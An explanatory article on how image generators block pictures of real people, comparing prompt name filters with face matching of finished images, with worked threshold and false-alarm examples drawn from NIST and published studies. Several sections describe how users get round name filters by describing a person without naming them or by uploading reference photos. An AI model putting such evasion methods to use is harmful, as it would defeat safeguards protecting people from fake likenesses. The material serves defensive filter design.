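# Combining prompt name filters with output face matching to block depictions of real people

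## How image generators check requests and finished pictures

An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Developers train these systems on large collections of captioned images, and the captions often name the people shown, so a generator can draw many famous people from a name alone. OpenAI acknowledged this about ChatGPT's generator in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all put some limit on this because a convincing fake photograph of a real person can be used for fraud, sexual abuse or political deception.

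A company can block depictions of real people at two points. A *name filter* checks the text of a request for references to real people, using a list, a classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories) or a language model. *Output face matching* compares each face in the generated picture with stored faces of known people before the user sees the picture. Some services may use both, but few companies publish enough detail for an outsider to be sure.

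### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of a named politician asleep on a heap of unpaid bills. The user also attaches a press photograph of the politician as a *reference image*, which is an uploaded picture for the generator to copy or edit.

The first check happens before the generator starts drawing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a large language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses a request that breaks them. The previous version used text classifiers for this check, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Blocklists are an older method. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that OpenAI kept blocklists of words and names for DALL·E 3, which it launched in 2023, and extended them to cover specific public figures.

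A text check, whatever its method, can find the politician's name or a phrase that plainly means the politician, but it can't examine the face that the generator will draw. A name also doesn't settle which person the user means. There are many John Smiths, for example, and a few are famous. In a forum post called *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, one developer described asking Google's Imagen generator for a close-up of a man named John Smith in a sharp suit. The request failed with the code that Google assigns to celebrity prompts. This is a single, unverified complaint, and the developer may have misread the cause.

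OpenAI checks both prompts and uploaded images with a monitor, a multimodal model that takes in pictures as well as text, and stops the job if any input violates policy. The Images 2.5 card also describes a combined analysis of the prompt and uploaded image, aimed at malicious edits. This matters because a press photograph breaks no rule, and an instruction that mentions only "this man" contains no name for a filter to find, but together they can amount to a request for a faked arrest.

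A check can examine faces without recognising anyone. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI built a classifier that labelled uploaded photographs as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a less precise control, a setting that lets developers choose whether the generator may draw people and faces at all.

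Some systems rewrite the request after the first check and before drawing the picture. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT expanded the user's text into a fuller prompt and replaced the names of public figures with roles. In OpenAI's examples, Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" and LeBron James "a professional basketball player". Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician" in the same suit, a description that still greatly limits who the person could be. OpenAI also reported that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had explicitly requested. This was one of its reasons for adding a check on the finished picture.

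ChatGPT Images 2.0 still rewrites prompts, in a "thinking mode" that lets the system reason and search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn violating requests into safe ones. The position of a name filter therefore matters, because rewriting may remove a name from the prompt or, after a web search, perhaps add one. A filter placed before the rewriting checks what the user typed, while one placed after it checks the text the generator will receive.

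Once the generator has drawn the picture, the system can examine the finished face. OpenAI's monitor checks the image before display and withholds it if it violates policy. Google also checks both the prompt and the picture. Its documentation for Gemini image generation lists a "Celebrity" category with one error code for the prompt and another for the output image. The output code also appears in Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for Veo, its video generator, in a sample error message about a picture the user supplied. Google's celebrity check on images therefore apparently covers uploads as well as results.

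Users see different results depending on where the block happened. In Imagen, a blocked prompt returns an error message that suggests rephrasing. When outputs are blocked, a developer who requests four pictures may receive only two, with no reason given unless the developer has turned on a setting that reports reasons. A Gemini model can also decline a request itself, without any filter acting, and the user then usually gets a sentence of text. Anyone trying to tell from the outside which check stopped a picture has to distinguish these cases.

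A service that checks both prompts and finished pictures needs a rule for combining the results. OpenAI counts a bad picture as caught if either the prompt check or the image check flags it. A service that blocks if either check flags something follows an *either-flag rule*.

### Three kinds of output check

Output face matching first locates each face in the finished picture. A face recognition model then turns each face into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two pictures of the same person. The system compares this list with a *gallery*, the stored embeddings of the people it is supposed to recognise, and calculates a similarity score for each comparison. A score at or above the *match threshold* counts as a match and identifies the face as a particular person's. At any threshold, some strangers will score high enough to match. The *false match rate* is the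 share of comparisons between different people that wrongly count as matches. To cover a new person, the operator adds that person's embedding to the gallery without changing the model.

A celebrity classifier does not use a gallery. Its developers train it on labelled pictures to produce either a single score for "public figure" or a score for each person in a fixed set. They would normally have to retrain it to recognise someone who has just become famous, such as a previously unknown politician who has won an election. DALL·E 3 had an output classifier for public figures, but OpenAI did not explain how it recognised anyone. The company did describe its classifier for sexual imagery in detail, including its architecture (a small scoring model on top of an existing image model called CLIP).

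A *general image monitor* is a multimodal model that checks a picture against written policy, without a dedicated face gallery. Any ability it has to recognise the politician comes from its training, so nobody can look up which people it covers. But it can consider details that a face match leaves out, such as whether the picture looks like a photograph and what the person in it is doing. OpenAI trained the Images 2.5 monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about content policies. Neither of the two ChatGPT Images cards mentions face matching or explains whether or how the monitor identifies individuals.

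Google describes its celebrity filter in one line, as detecting "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity". That description fits both a system that matches faces against a gallery and a trained classifier, so calling the filter face recognition would be a guess.

All these checks, including name filters, can miss forbidden pictures. They can also stop a permitted request or picture, which is called a *false block*. *Recall* is the share of forbidden pictures that a check catches. Neither recall nor the number of false blocks means much until the company has decided what it forbids.

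### What "block real people" can mean

Even if the output check correctly identifies the sleeping politician, it is still unclear whether the user should get the picture, because companies have meant quite different things by "blocking real people."

DALL·E 3 enforced the strictest version, which bars any recognisable public figure. In *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, the technology site The Decoder published the instructions that ChatGPT received for using the generator. They prohibited images of politicians and other public figures outright, so even a gentle joke about one would be blocked. Midjourney was about as strict during the 2024 election season. For GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*, a reporter asked for an image of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands and got an error message from an "AI moderator". Midjourney's founder,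 David Holz, had explained that he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech.

As described, Google's filter covers photorealistic images. That includes a convincing photograph of a politician asleep at his desk, even if it is satire, but not an ink drawing of him with enormous ears.

Other rules depend on consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, forbid the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of a politician would probably pass, and a fake press photograph probably would not. OpenAI's video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, had a stricter rule. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI undertook to block public figures except those who used its "characters" feature, which let people register their own likeness and decide who could use it.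 Registering one's own face so that a service can permit or block its use is called *enrolment*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sora's users enrolled by recording themselves speaking and from several angles. Few politicians would enrol to let others satirise them, so Sora's rule excluded most satire of living politicians. Dead people cannot enrol, but in its first days the app let users make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X.

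A consent policy can also allow depiction until the person objects. From March 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they had opted out, and it named satire and political speech among the benefits. The company's head of model behaviour at the time defended the choice in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, writing that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection. She acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the depicted person are hard to separate. Four months later, in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI kept the opt-out form for public figures but forbade users to edit pictures of any real individual without explicit consent. Under these two rules, the generator may draw the sleeping politician from his name but not from the attached press photograph.

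Midjourney's current rule, as recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, bars users from making images of real people "that could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* also prohibit inflammatory images of public figures and images for political campaigns. The same picture of a sleeping politician might therefore be allowed on a birthday card but forbidden on a campaign leaflet, and an output check can't distinguish the two uses from the image alone.

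A filter can identify a person correctly and still block a permitted use. In a forum post titled *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer complained that Google's video filter had stopped a service built around one artist, although the developer had a signed licence from that artist. Google keeps an allowlist of approved projects for such uses. If the developer's account is accurate, the system recognised the artist but had no record of the artist's permission, which a face match can't establish.

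### What counts as a depiction

Each of these policies covers photorealistic likenesses in at least some circumstances, but they differ on caricature. Google's wording leaves it out, whereas DALL·E 3 removed LeBron James's name from a request for a digital painting, so a painted likeness evidently counted there. Caricatures are also harder to match automatically, because a cartoonist exaggerates the features by which people recognise a face. A human viewer may recognise a politician at once where a face recognition model trained on photographs may not.

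Accidental resemblance is harder to judge. Sometimes a generator draws a real person whom the user never named, as early DALL·E 3 could when the prompt mentioned only "a famous pop-star". A rule against depicting public figures should cover such a picture, whatever the user intended. At other times the generator invents a face that happens to look like someone, which is bound to happen occasionally with billions of faces to resemble. If ordinary viewers would take the picture for that person, it harms them about as much as a requested picture would, but if the only evidence of a match is the similarity score, blocking the picture is a mistake. Google's one-line description gives no test for telling these situations apart. In practice, the operator who sets the match threshold decides, perhaps without having considered the question.

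### Four positions on enforcement

People who agree on a policy can still disagree about how to enforce it. Some would rely on names, because a text check takes little computation, runs before the image is generated and requires no store of faces. Others would add face matching, because a picture can show a politician whom the prompt never mentioned. Others would prefer a general image monitor, which judges the whole picture without a gallery of faces; OpenAI's published design comes closest to this. A fourth group would compare generated faces only with those of people who have registered their faces and stated what others may do with them.

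## The case for filtering names in the prompt

The simplest way to get a picture of a politician from an image generator is to type the politician's name. A name filter can block that request before the generator produces an image, so the service doesn't have to rely on a later check to catch the fake photograph. Blocking the request early also saves the computation needed to generate the picture.

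Refusing a prompt can also be useful to the user. A service that finds a listed name can show the user which words caused the block, so the user can change them. Someone whose finished picture fails a face match may have typed nothing wrong and has no obvious remedy. In practice, companies explain less than they could. The developer who asked Imagen for John Smith got a support code and a suggestion to rephrase, with no hint that the name was the problem. Someone replying in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity* guessed that it was and suggested removing it. Another developer in the thread, annoyed by Imagen's filters in general, wrote that "people will rewrite a prompt at most once". If that is right, a vague message loses much of the advantage of refusing at the prompt.

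The strongest argument for name filters is probably that they need only text, whereas face matching needs a gallery with a face embedding for everyone it covers. A senator who objects to AI pictures of herself can give the company her name without giving it any data about her face. Someone who steals the blocklist learns little beyond the names of famous people.

### From typed text to a listed name

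A computer treats "José" and "JOSE" as different strings, so a name filter first normalises names. It reduces variants to a common form by converting capitals to lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and perhaps dropping accents. Banks have the same problem when they check customers and payments against lists of sanctioned people and organisations. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) normalised names and addresses this way and also expanded common abbreviations. They warn that this step can introduce errors, since "St." may stand for "street" or "saint".

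The filter then looks up the normalised text in a list. Each person needs several entries, because people have nicknames, stage names and former names, and users write in different scripts. Ukraine's president appears in English as Zelensky, Zelenskyy and Zelenskiy, and his name has different Cyrillic spellings in Ukrainian and Russian. An operator can store all of these, but automatic conversion between scripts is less reliable. Allen and Hatfield excluded individuals' names from their tests because sanctions lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. They also expected normalisation to work less well for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi.

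Someone has to decide which names to block. OpenAI drew on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the behaviour of early users when it compiled the blocklists for DALL·E 3. A list like this will always lag a little behind the news, but the operator can easily correct it, for example by adding the name of a previously unknown candidate who wins an election.

### Misspellings and strangers

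Users misspell names, sometimes on purpose. A filter can catch these misspellings with fuzzy matching, which flags strings that are close to a listed name. Closeness is often measured by edit distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer string, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a similarity score out of 100.

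Suppose the blocklist contains an invented minister called Marta Keller. Her name has 12 characters, including the space, so one edit lowers the match score by about 8 points.

| Name in the request | Edits | Score | Whom the user means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Keler | 1 | 92 | The minister, with a letter missing |
| Maria Keller | 1 | 92 | Somebody else |
| Matra Keller | 2 | 83 | The minister, with two letters swapped |
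| Mario Keller | 2 | 83 | Somebody else |

A filter with a threshold of 95 misses both misspellings. At 90 it catches the first but also blocks everyone called Maria Keller, and at 80 it catches both but also blocks Mario. No threshold separates the misspellings from the strangers' names, because their scores are identical. False blocks can also outnumber correct ones, because ordinary names are common. If 10 users a day misspell the minister's name with one wrong letter and 200 write about some Maria Keller, about 95 per cent of the approximate matches at a threshold of 90 are false blocks. A real blocklist may have thousands of entries, and each one increases the chance that an ordinary name will be blocked by mistake.

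Allen and Hatfield measured the same trade-off. As they raised the threshold from 80 to 95, a larger share of the fuzzy methods' matches were correct, but they missed many more true matches. Over that range, language models produced 92 per cent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 per cent more true ones, but they needed about three minutes for 400 comparisons that took the fuzzy methods about seven milliseconds.

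The two researchers therefore suggest using the methods in sequence. Their system accepts an exact match at once. Otherwise it calculates a fuzzy score, dismisses anything below 45, accepts anything above 98 and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The design would suit an image generator, although the results may not carry over in full. Allen and Hatfield tested the names and addresses of organisations, which contain clues such as "Ltd" that a personal name lacks. But an image prompt often supplies context that a bare string does not. In a request for "my grandmother Maria Keller on her eightieth birthday", the context is a good reason for the language model to let it through.

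### One name, several people

An exact match can also point to the wrong person, as it may have done with John Smith. The filter can check the rest of the request for evidence of who is meant, such as an occupation, a period or a relationship to the user. If that isn't enough, the service can ask the user. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper about prompts that hint at a subject without naming it, recommends asking users to clarify ambiguous requests that might produce a harmful picture. Asking takes little compute if it happens before the generator has drawn anything. A dishonest user can still give a false answer, such as saying that John Smith is a neighbour.

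A user who sincerely means a neighbour with the same name as a celebrity may still get the celebrity's face. This can happen if the generator's training pictures don't include the neighbour and connect the name mostly with the celebrity. A name filter therefore has to allow for the face the generator is likely to produce as well as the person the user meant.

### Which names a generator can draw

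Most names in a prompt are harmless because the generator was trained on too few pictures of the people with those names to reproduce their likenesses. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the imitation threshold, which they define as the smallest number of training pictures from which a model can produce a recognisable likeness of a person or a recognisable version of an artist's style.

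The direct way to find this number would be to train a model repeatedly, each time with a different number of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a subject with 100,000 available pictures. They instead compared many people within three versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion (1.1, 1.5 and 2.1), whose training data anyone could inspect.

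The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some with very few training pictures and others with a great many. To count the pictures, they searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to discard images in which the person did not appear. Across the study, about 40 per cent of the images whose captions mentioned a subject did not show it. They then generated 1,000 portraits of each person, 200 from each of five prompts, and measured how similar the generated faces were to the real ones in the training data. The similarity was close to zero for people with few training pictures and rose sharply for people with more. The researchers located the rise using a statistical test for sudden changes in an average.

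For versions 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, it was 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities. Verma and colleagues summarise their results as a range of 200 to 600 pictures. The two older models were trained on 2.3 billion captioned images, of which 364 is only about one in six million. The team also asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities, 20 above the threshold and 20 below. The ratings correlated closely with the automatic scores (0.85) and agreed with the threshold 82.5 per cent of the time.

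The list of names to filter is finite because it only needs to include people whose names appear often enough in the training captions for the model to reproduce their faces. A developer who has the captions can count how often each name occurs and list every name above a cautious threshold. The developer can mostly leave out private individuals with a dozen captioned photographs online, since typing their names would produce an image of someone else.

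The threshold is an average for a group, and some people depart from it. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, but Stable Diffusion drew her fairly well because there were another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". The model's text encoder, which converts words into numbers that guide the drawing, represented the two spellings almost identically. A filter that listed only one spelling would have missed the other, which is the best argument for storing aliases. Listing someone the model draws poorly is a less serious error because it does little harm. Cacee Cobb, for example, had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model drew her poorly.

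Copying these numbers into a filter for a current generator would be a mistake. Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers hold for other models, and they assume that a model learns equally from every picture of a person, which they admit is not quite true. The threshold also does not apply when a user uploads a reference image, because that single image supplies the face.

### Replacing the name with a role

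A service that finds a name can rewrite the request instead of refusing it, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3 in 2023. In OpenAI's example, the request was for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, and ChatGPT replaced him with "a political leader". A user who wanted a joke about politicians in general still got one without having to start again.

The rewrite removed only the name, but a generator responds to the whole prompt. The training pictures captioned "political leader" show actual leaders, probably including a small number of heavily photographed ones, so the phrase alone can make the drawing resemble a real person. Each further detail about a person's age, nationality, hair or usual clothes narrows the choice of faces. A ukulele may not narrow it much, but a well-known uniform could.

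OpenAI found that the early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes depicted public figures the prompt had not named. Its outside testers also produced recognisable public figures on purpose, using words that hinted at who they were. OpenAI tightened its safeguards before launch and then found far fewer such pictures in its own tests.

More thorough rewriting would remove the suggestive details too, but the picture would be further from what the user wanted. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. The company also tried a second round of rewriting by GPT-4, mainly to make ChatGPT's descriptions of people more varied. This raised the score for following OpenAI's guidelines from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without it after weighing delay, performance and user experience. Rewriting also loses one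 advantage of a name filter if the service does it silently, because a user who asks for Kim Jong-un and gets a stranger may conclude that the generator is bad at faces.

### Descriptions without a name

Critics of blocklists point out that users can describe a person without naming them. Yang and colleagues tested this on six image generators of the time. They had GPT-4 write about 300 short descriptions of celebrities, leaving out the names, and generated four pictures from each. A face recognition model compared the pictures with real photographs. The generators drew very famous people more reliably than less famous ones, and politicians, actors and athletes more reliably than artists and poets. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 succeeded less often than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and tended to invent people who fitted part of the description, which Yang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's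 privacy rules.

The criticism is correct for a plain list of names, which cannot contain every description of everyone on it. But a name filter can also use a language model to work out whom a description refers to, then apply the same rule as it would to the name. Defenders can add that if a description is precise enough to lead a generator to one person's face, a language model should usually be able to name that person. This is plausible for descriptions that mention a career or a famous event, but less convincing for purely visual ones, because a generator may associate a hairstyle and a pair of glasses with a particular face even when the words alone would not identify anybody.

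The recent evidence for this reply is encouraging but indirect, and some of it comes from research on search engines. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify things from vague descriptions by people who cannot remember what those things are called. The 622 test queries included 53 about celebrities, written by people who recognised the face in a photograph but could not recall the name. One of them remembered Jerry O'Connell as an actor from television commercials, possibly for casinos, and from a talk show with several women.

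Each system had to find the right article among 6.4 million from Wikipedia. One of several measures was reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right article comes first, one half when it comes second, and so on. The best system averaged 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the better of two standard keyword searches. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) reports that one team's best method used a language model to reorder the candidates. That team's top entry averaged 0.37. All these averages also cover films, landmarks and cheeses, so they do not show how well the systems did on celebrities alone.

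*AgentDoxx* (2026) tested more directly whether language models can name people. It gave models with web search texts from which identifying details had been removed. The best configuration correctly named 61 of 74 professors, and none of the guesses about professors that it marked as confident were wrong. For filmmakers, the best result was only 25 of 121. A generator can rarely depict professors from its training alone, so the success with them is less reassuring than it looks.

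Neither line of research used prompts written for image generators. The people in the search competition were trying to be understood, while someone evading a filter wants the generator to depict the person and the filter to fail. Every query in the competition also had a correct answer, but most people in image prompts are nobody in particular. A language model that matched every generic description, such as "an elderly man on a park bench", to a celebrity would produce many false blocks.

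OpenAI already runs language-model checks on requests before ChatGPT Images 2.5 generates an image, but it publishes results only for its safety system as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how often these checks recognise a person from a description. Such a check also takes longer than a blocklist, especially if it searches the web, and when a user asks about a refusal, the company has no list entry to point to.

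## The case for matching faces in the finished picture

A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe harms him because people who see it think he took the bribe. They don't see the prompt, so it doesn't matter to them whether the user typed his name, described him without naming him, or uploaded a press photograph and asked for "this man" holding an envelope. Supporters of output face matching therefore argue that the service should check the likeness in the finished picture. It can do this before anyone sees the picture, however the user asked for it.

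Text is often a poor guide to who is in a picture. Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random images from Stable Diffusion's training data, looking for the ten most popular celebrities in their study. They found Abraham Lincoln's face 52 times and Donald Trump's 16 times, but only one of the Lincoln captions mentioned Lincoln and none of the Trump captions mentioned Trump. Some of these matches may be mistakes, and people write captions differently from prompts.

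A face check can also be more lenient than a name filter. If someone asks for a picture of a neighbour called John Smith and the generator invents a stranger, the face will probably match nobody and the user will get the picture. The face check would probably also let through a bad likeness of a celebrity, such as Stable Diffusion's pictures of Cacee Cobb. This advantage disappears if the service has already refused the prompt.

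Face matching needs no list of nicknames or foreign spellings, and no estimate of which people a particular generator can draw. When a company releases a better generator, more names become risky, but the company can keep the same gallery because the system compares faces the same way whatever model drew them.

### From a picture to a match

A face detector first marks the position of each face and of a few landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system then aligns each face by rotating and scaling it until the landmarks are in standard positions, and crops away most of the background. This keeps a tilted head or a distant camera from affecting the result too much.

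Next, a face recognition model computes the face embedding, which usually contains several hundred numbers. Developers train the model on many photographs of many people until it can reliably tell the people apart.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two embeddings. The system multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other and adds the products. It then divides the total by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the faces are more alike.

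Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and a generated face gave (0.6, 0.8, 0). The gallery contains Marta Keller, the invented minister, at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an actress at (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The minister's similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the actress's is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The system takes the higher score and, with a match threshold of 0.7, would identify the face as the minister's and withhold the picture.

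The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, calls this a one-to-many search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the system compares the new face with every gallery entry and sorts the scores. Most one-to-many algorithms work this way, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Others arrange the gallery as an index, such as a graph that links similar faces, so they don't have to compare the new face with every entry. An index can be much faster, but NIST warns that deleting somebody from one may not be simple, which could make it difficult for a service to keep a promise to remove people on request.

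### Building and updating the gallery

Verma and colleagues collected reference photographs of their 800 celebrities and politicians using a method that would also suit an operator building a gallery. They searched for each person's name on Google Images and downloaded the first hundred results. They computed an embedding for every face and had an algorithm select a group of at least ten faces that were as similar to each other as possible. They expected that the largest group of matching faces would usually belong to the person named in the search. They then checked the selected faces by eye and replaced any wrong ones, keeping between five and ten photographs of each person.

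The manual check was necessary because, in a search for Miguel Bezos, every face the algorithm selected belonged to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In an image generator's gallery, this mistake would leave Miguel unprotected and block pictures of Jeff under Miguel's name. The mistake might go unnoticed under a rule that bars all public figures, since the service should block Jeff anyway, but under an opt-out rule, Miguel's objection would stop pictures of Jeff, who may not have objected.

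The choice of photographs also affects what the system catches. Stable Diffusion's training pictures of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with various hairstyles and beards, but the model drew only one version of him, middle-aged and bald with little or no beard. If the gallery contained only a photograph of a young Jackson with hair, the system might miss him. An operator can reduce this risk by checking how the generator usually draws a person and including photographs that look similar.

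Adding a person to the gallery takes only a few photographs, but the gallery still needs maintenance because faces change. NIST lists photographs that are many years old as a cause of missed matches. Replacing the face recognition model takes more work. Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so the operator must recompute the whole gallery from photographs it has kept or collected again. The operator also takes on legal duties wherever privacy law treats the embeddings as biometric data.

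### Setting the match threshold

Verma and colleagues chose a threshold by comparing their reference photographs with each other. The lowest similarity between photographs of the same person was 0.56, and the highest between photographs of different people was 0.36. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups, so they used the midpoint, 0.46.

An operator shouldn't expect such a clean gap. The team selected most of its photographs for their similarity to one another, which raises the same-person scores. The values are also averages, so they can hide an unusual pair of photographs. A service that checks millions of pictures will also encounter many more lookalikes than a study of a few hundred people.

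A similarity score of 0.46 also does not mean the same thing in every system. Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST notes that a threshold may not even carry over to the next version of the same algorithm. Scores are also not probabilities, so 0.46 does not mean a 46 per cent chance that two faces belong to the same person.

Generated faces may also need a different threshold from photographs. In Verma and colleagues' study, the average similarity between generated and real faces was only about 0.5 even for the people the model drew best. It was 0.26 for Thandiwe Newton, but only 0.01 and 0.04 for people with a similar number of counted pictures. These averages cover 1,000 portraits per person, and a filter that uses the best match for each picture would produce somewhat higher scores. Even so, a threshold of 0.46 could miss many pictures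 that a viewer would recognise. A threshold low enough to catch those pictures could be as low as the similarity scores between strangers.

Operators usually start by choosing the false-alarm rate they will accept. A false alarm is a match between a person who isn't in the gallery and somebody who is. To measure the rate, an operator could generate 100,000 pictures of nobody in particular, search the gallery for each face and count the matches at each threshold. If the target is 0.1 per cent, the operator would pick the threshold at which about 100 pictures match. The operator would then generate pictures of people who are in the gallery and count how many the system misses at that threshold. The test has to use the full gallery, because the number of false alarms depends heavily on its size.

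### How a large gallery multiplies false alarms

A false match rate describes a single comparison between two different people, but a search makes thousands of comparisons. Call the false match rate *f* and the number of people in the gallery *N*. A stranger's face avoids matching one gallery entry with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids matching all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

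1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *f* is much smaller than 1/*N*, this is close to *N* × *f*. NIST gives both versions. With a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | Chance that a stranger's face matches somebody |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |

Pictures with several faces are more likely to cause a false alarm. Checking ten strangers at a dinner table against a gallery of 10,000 people takes 100,000 comparisons, so the service would block about 9.5 per cent of such pictures.

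A hypothetical example shows what a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could mean for users. Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 pictures with one face each, and 5,000 of them (0.5 per cent) show real public figures whom the service wants to block. The service checks each face against a gallery of 10,000 people, with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison and a recall of 90 per cent. The check correctly blocks 4,500 pictures and wrongly blocks about 9,900 of the other 995,000, or about 1 per cent.

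So the check catches nine out of ten forbidden pictures and lets through 99 per cent of permitted ones, yet 69 per cent of the pictures it blocks should have gone to the user, because permitted pictures far outnumber forbidden ones. NIST describes the same problem with watchlists at football stadiums, where cameras may scan tens of thousands of people a day and almost none are on the list, so most false alarms affect bystanders. At an aircraft gate, by contrast, nearly everyone has a ticket and belongs in the gallery. An image generator with many users and few forbidden requests is more like the stadium.

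### Lookalikes and groups of similar faces

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't true of real faces. If an invented woman resembles one actress in the gallery, she is more likely to resemble that actress's sister, or another actress with similar features. Identical twins are the extreme case. Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, estimates that 0.7 per cent of people in the United States are identical twins.

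For a given average false match rate, lookalikes don't increase the expected number of false matches, which is still *N* × *f*, but they concentrate those matches on fewer faces. One face may match five celebrities while thousands match nobody, so the share of pictures blocked can be lower than the formula suggests. But the same faces are blocked repeatedly. A novelist who wants twenty illustrations of one invented heroine could lose nearly all of them because the heroine looks like an actress.

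The false match rate may also be wrong for generated faces. Developers measure it on photographs of ordinary people, whereas image generators learn disproportionately from photographs of famous people. If the faces a generator invents look slightly more like film stars than the general population does, false matches will be more common than developers measured. This is plausible, but an operator would have to test it on pictures from its own generator.

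False match rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. It assumes a false match rate of one in 100,000 between two different women, one in 10 million between two different men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has about a 20 per cent chance of a false match, 25 times the 0.8 per cent chance for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

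The measured differences can be larger still. NIST tested algorithms on a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. For one algorithm, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The gallery contained a little over three times as many East Asian women, which gave their faces more chances to match, but the adjusted rate was still about 60 times as high. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so an operator can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different supplier.

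Age also affects false match rates. NIST examined one algorithm at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. At one in 72, if comparisons are independent as the formula assumes, a gallery with only 50 such women would give an invented woman from the same group about a 50 per cent chance of a false match. A service wouldn't choose so loose a threshold for a large gallery, but if it relied on the developer's overall rate, it could still badly underestimate the risk for some groups.

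Sharper pictures won't solve this, because false matches arise mainly from anatomical similarity between two faces and occur even in pristine images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. One possible cause of the differences between groups is that developers trained an algorithm on too few faces from some of them. In a news release about its 2019 study of these differences, NIST reported higher false-alarm rates for African American women, but not in every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

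NIST recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false-alarm rate. This protects people in that group from excessive false blocks. But a system usually applies one threshold to everybody, so raising it makes the system miss more real matches among people whose faces it already distinguished well.

### How accurate face recognition is now

The best algorithms perform much better on photographs than the algorithm in the illustrative example does. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 per cent of people in the gallery, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If a face filter achieved that false-alarm rate in the example, it would wrongly block about 1,000 pictures instead of 9,900.

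More recent results suggest that accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition company, announced in August that it had ranked first in most scenarios in NIST's latest one-to-many test, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. It also said its errors in the visa and border test had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but any likely gallery of public figures would hold far fewer than 12 million people, so its size alone shouldn't make accurate search impossible.

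Not every search algorithm follows the formula. Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery, and NIST has found algorithms whose false-alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An operator using one of these could add people without the steep rise in false alarms shown in the table above. The operator would still have to test the complete system, because the false match rate for two faces no longer predicts the false-alarm rate of a search.

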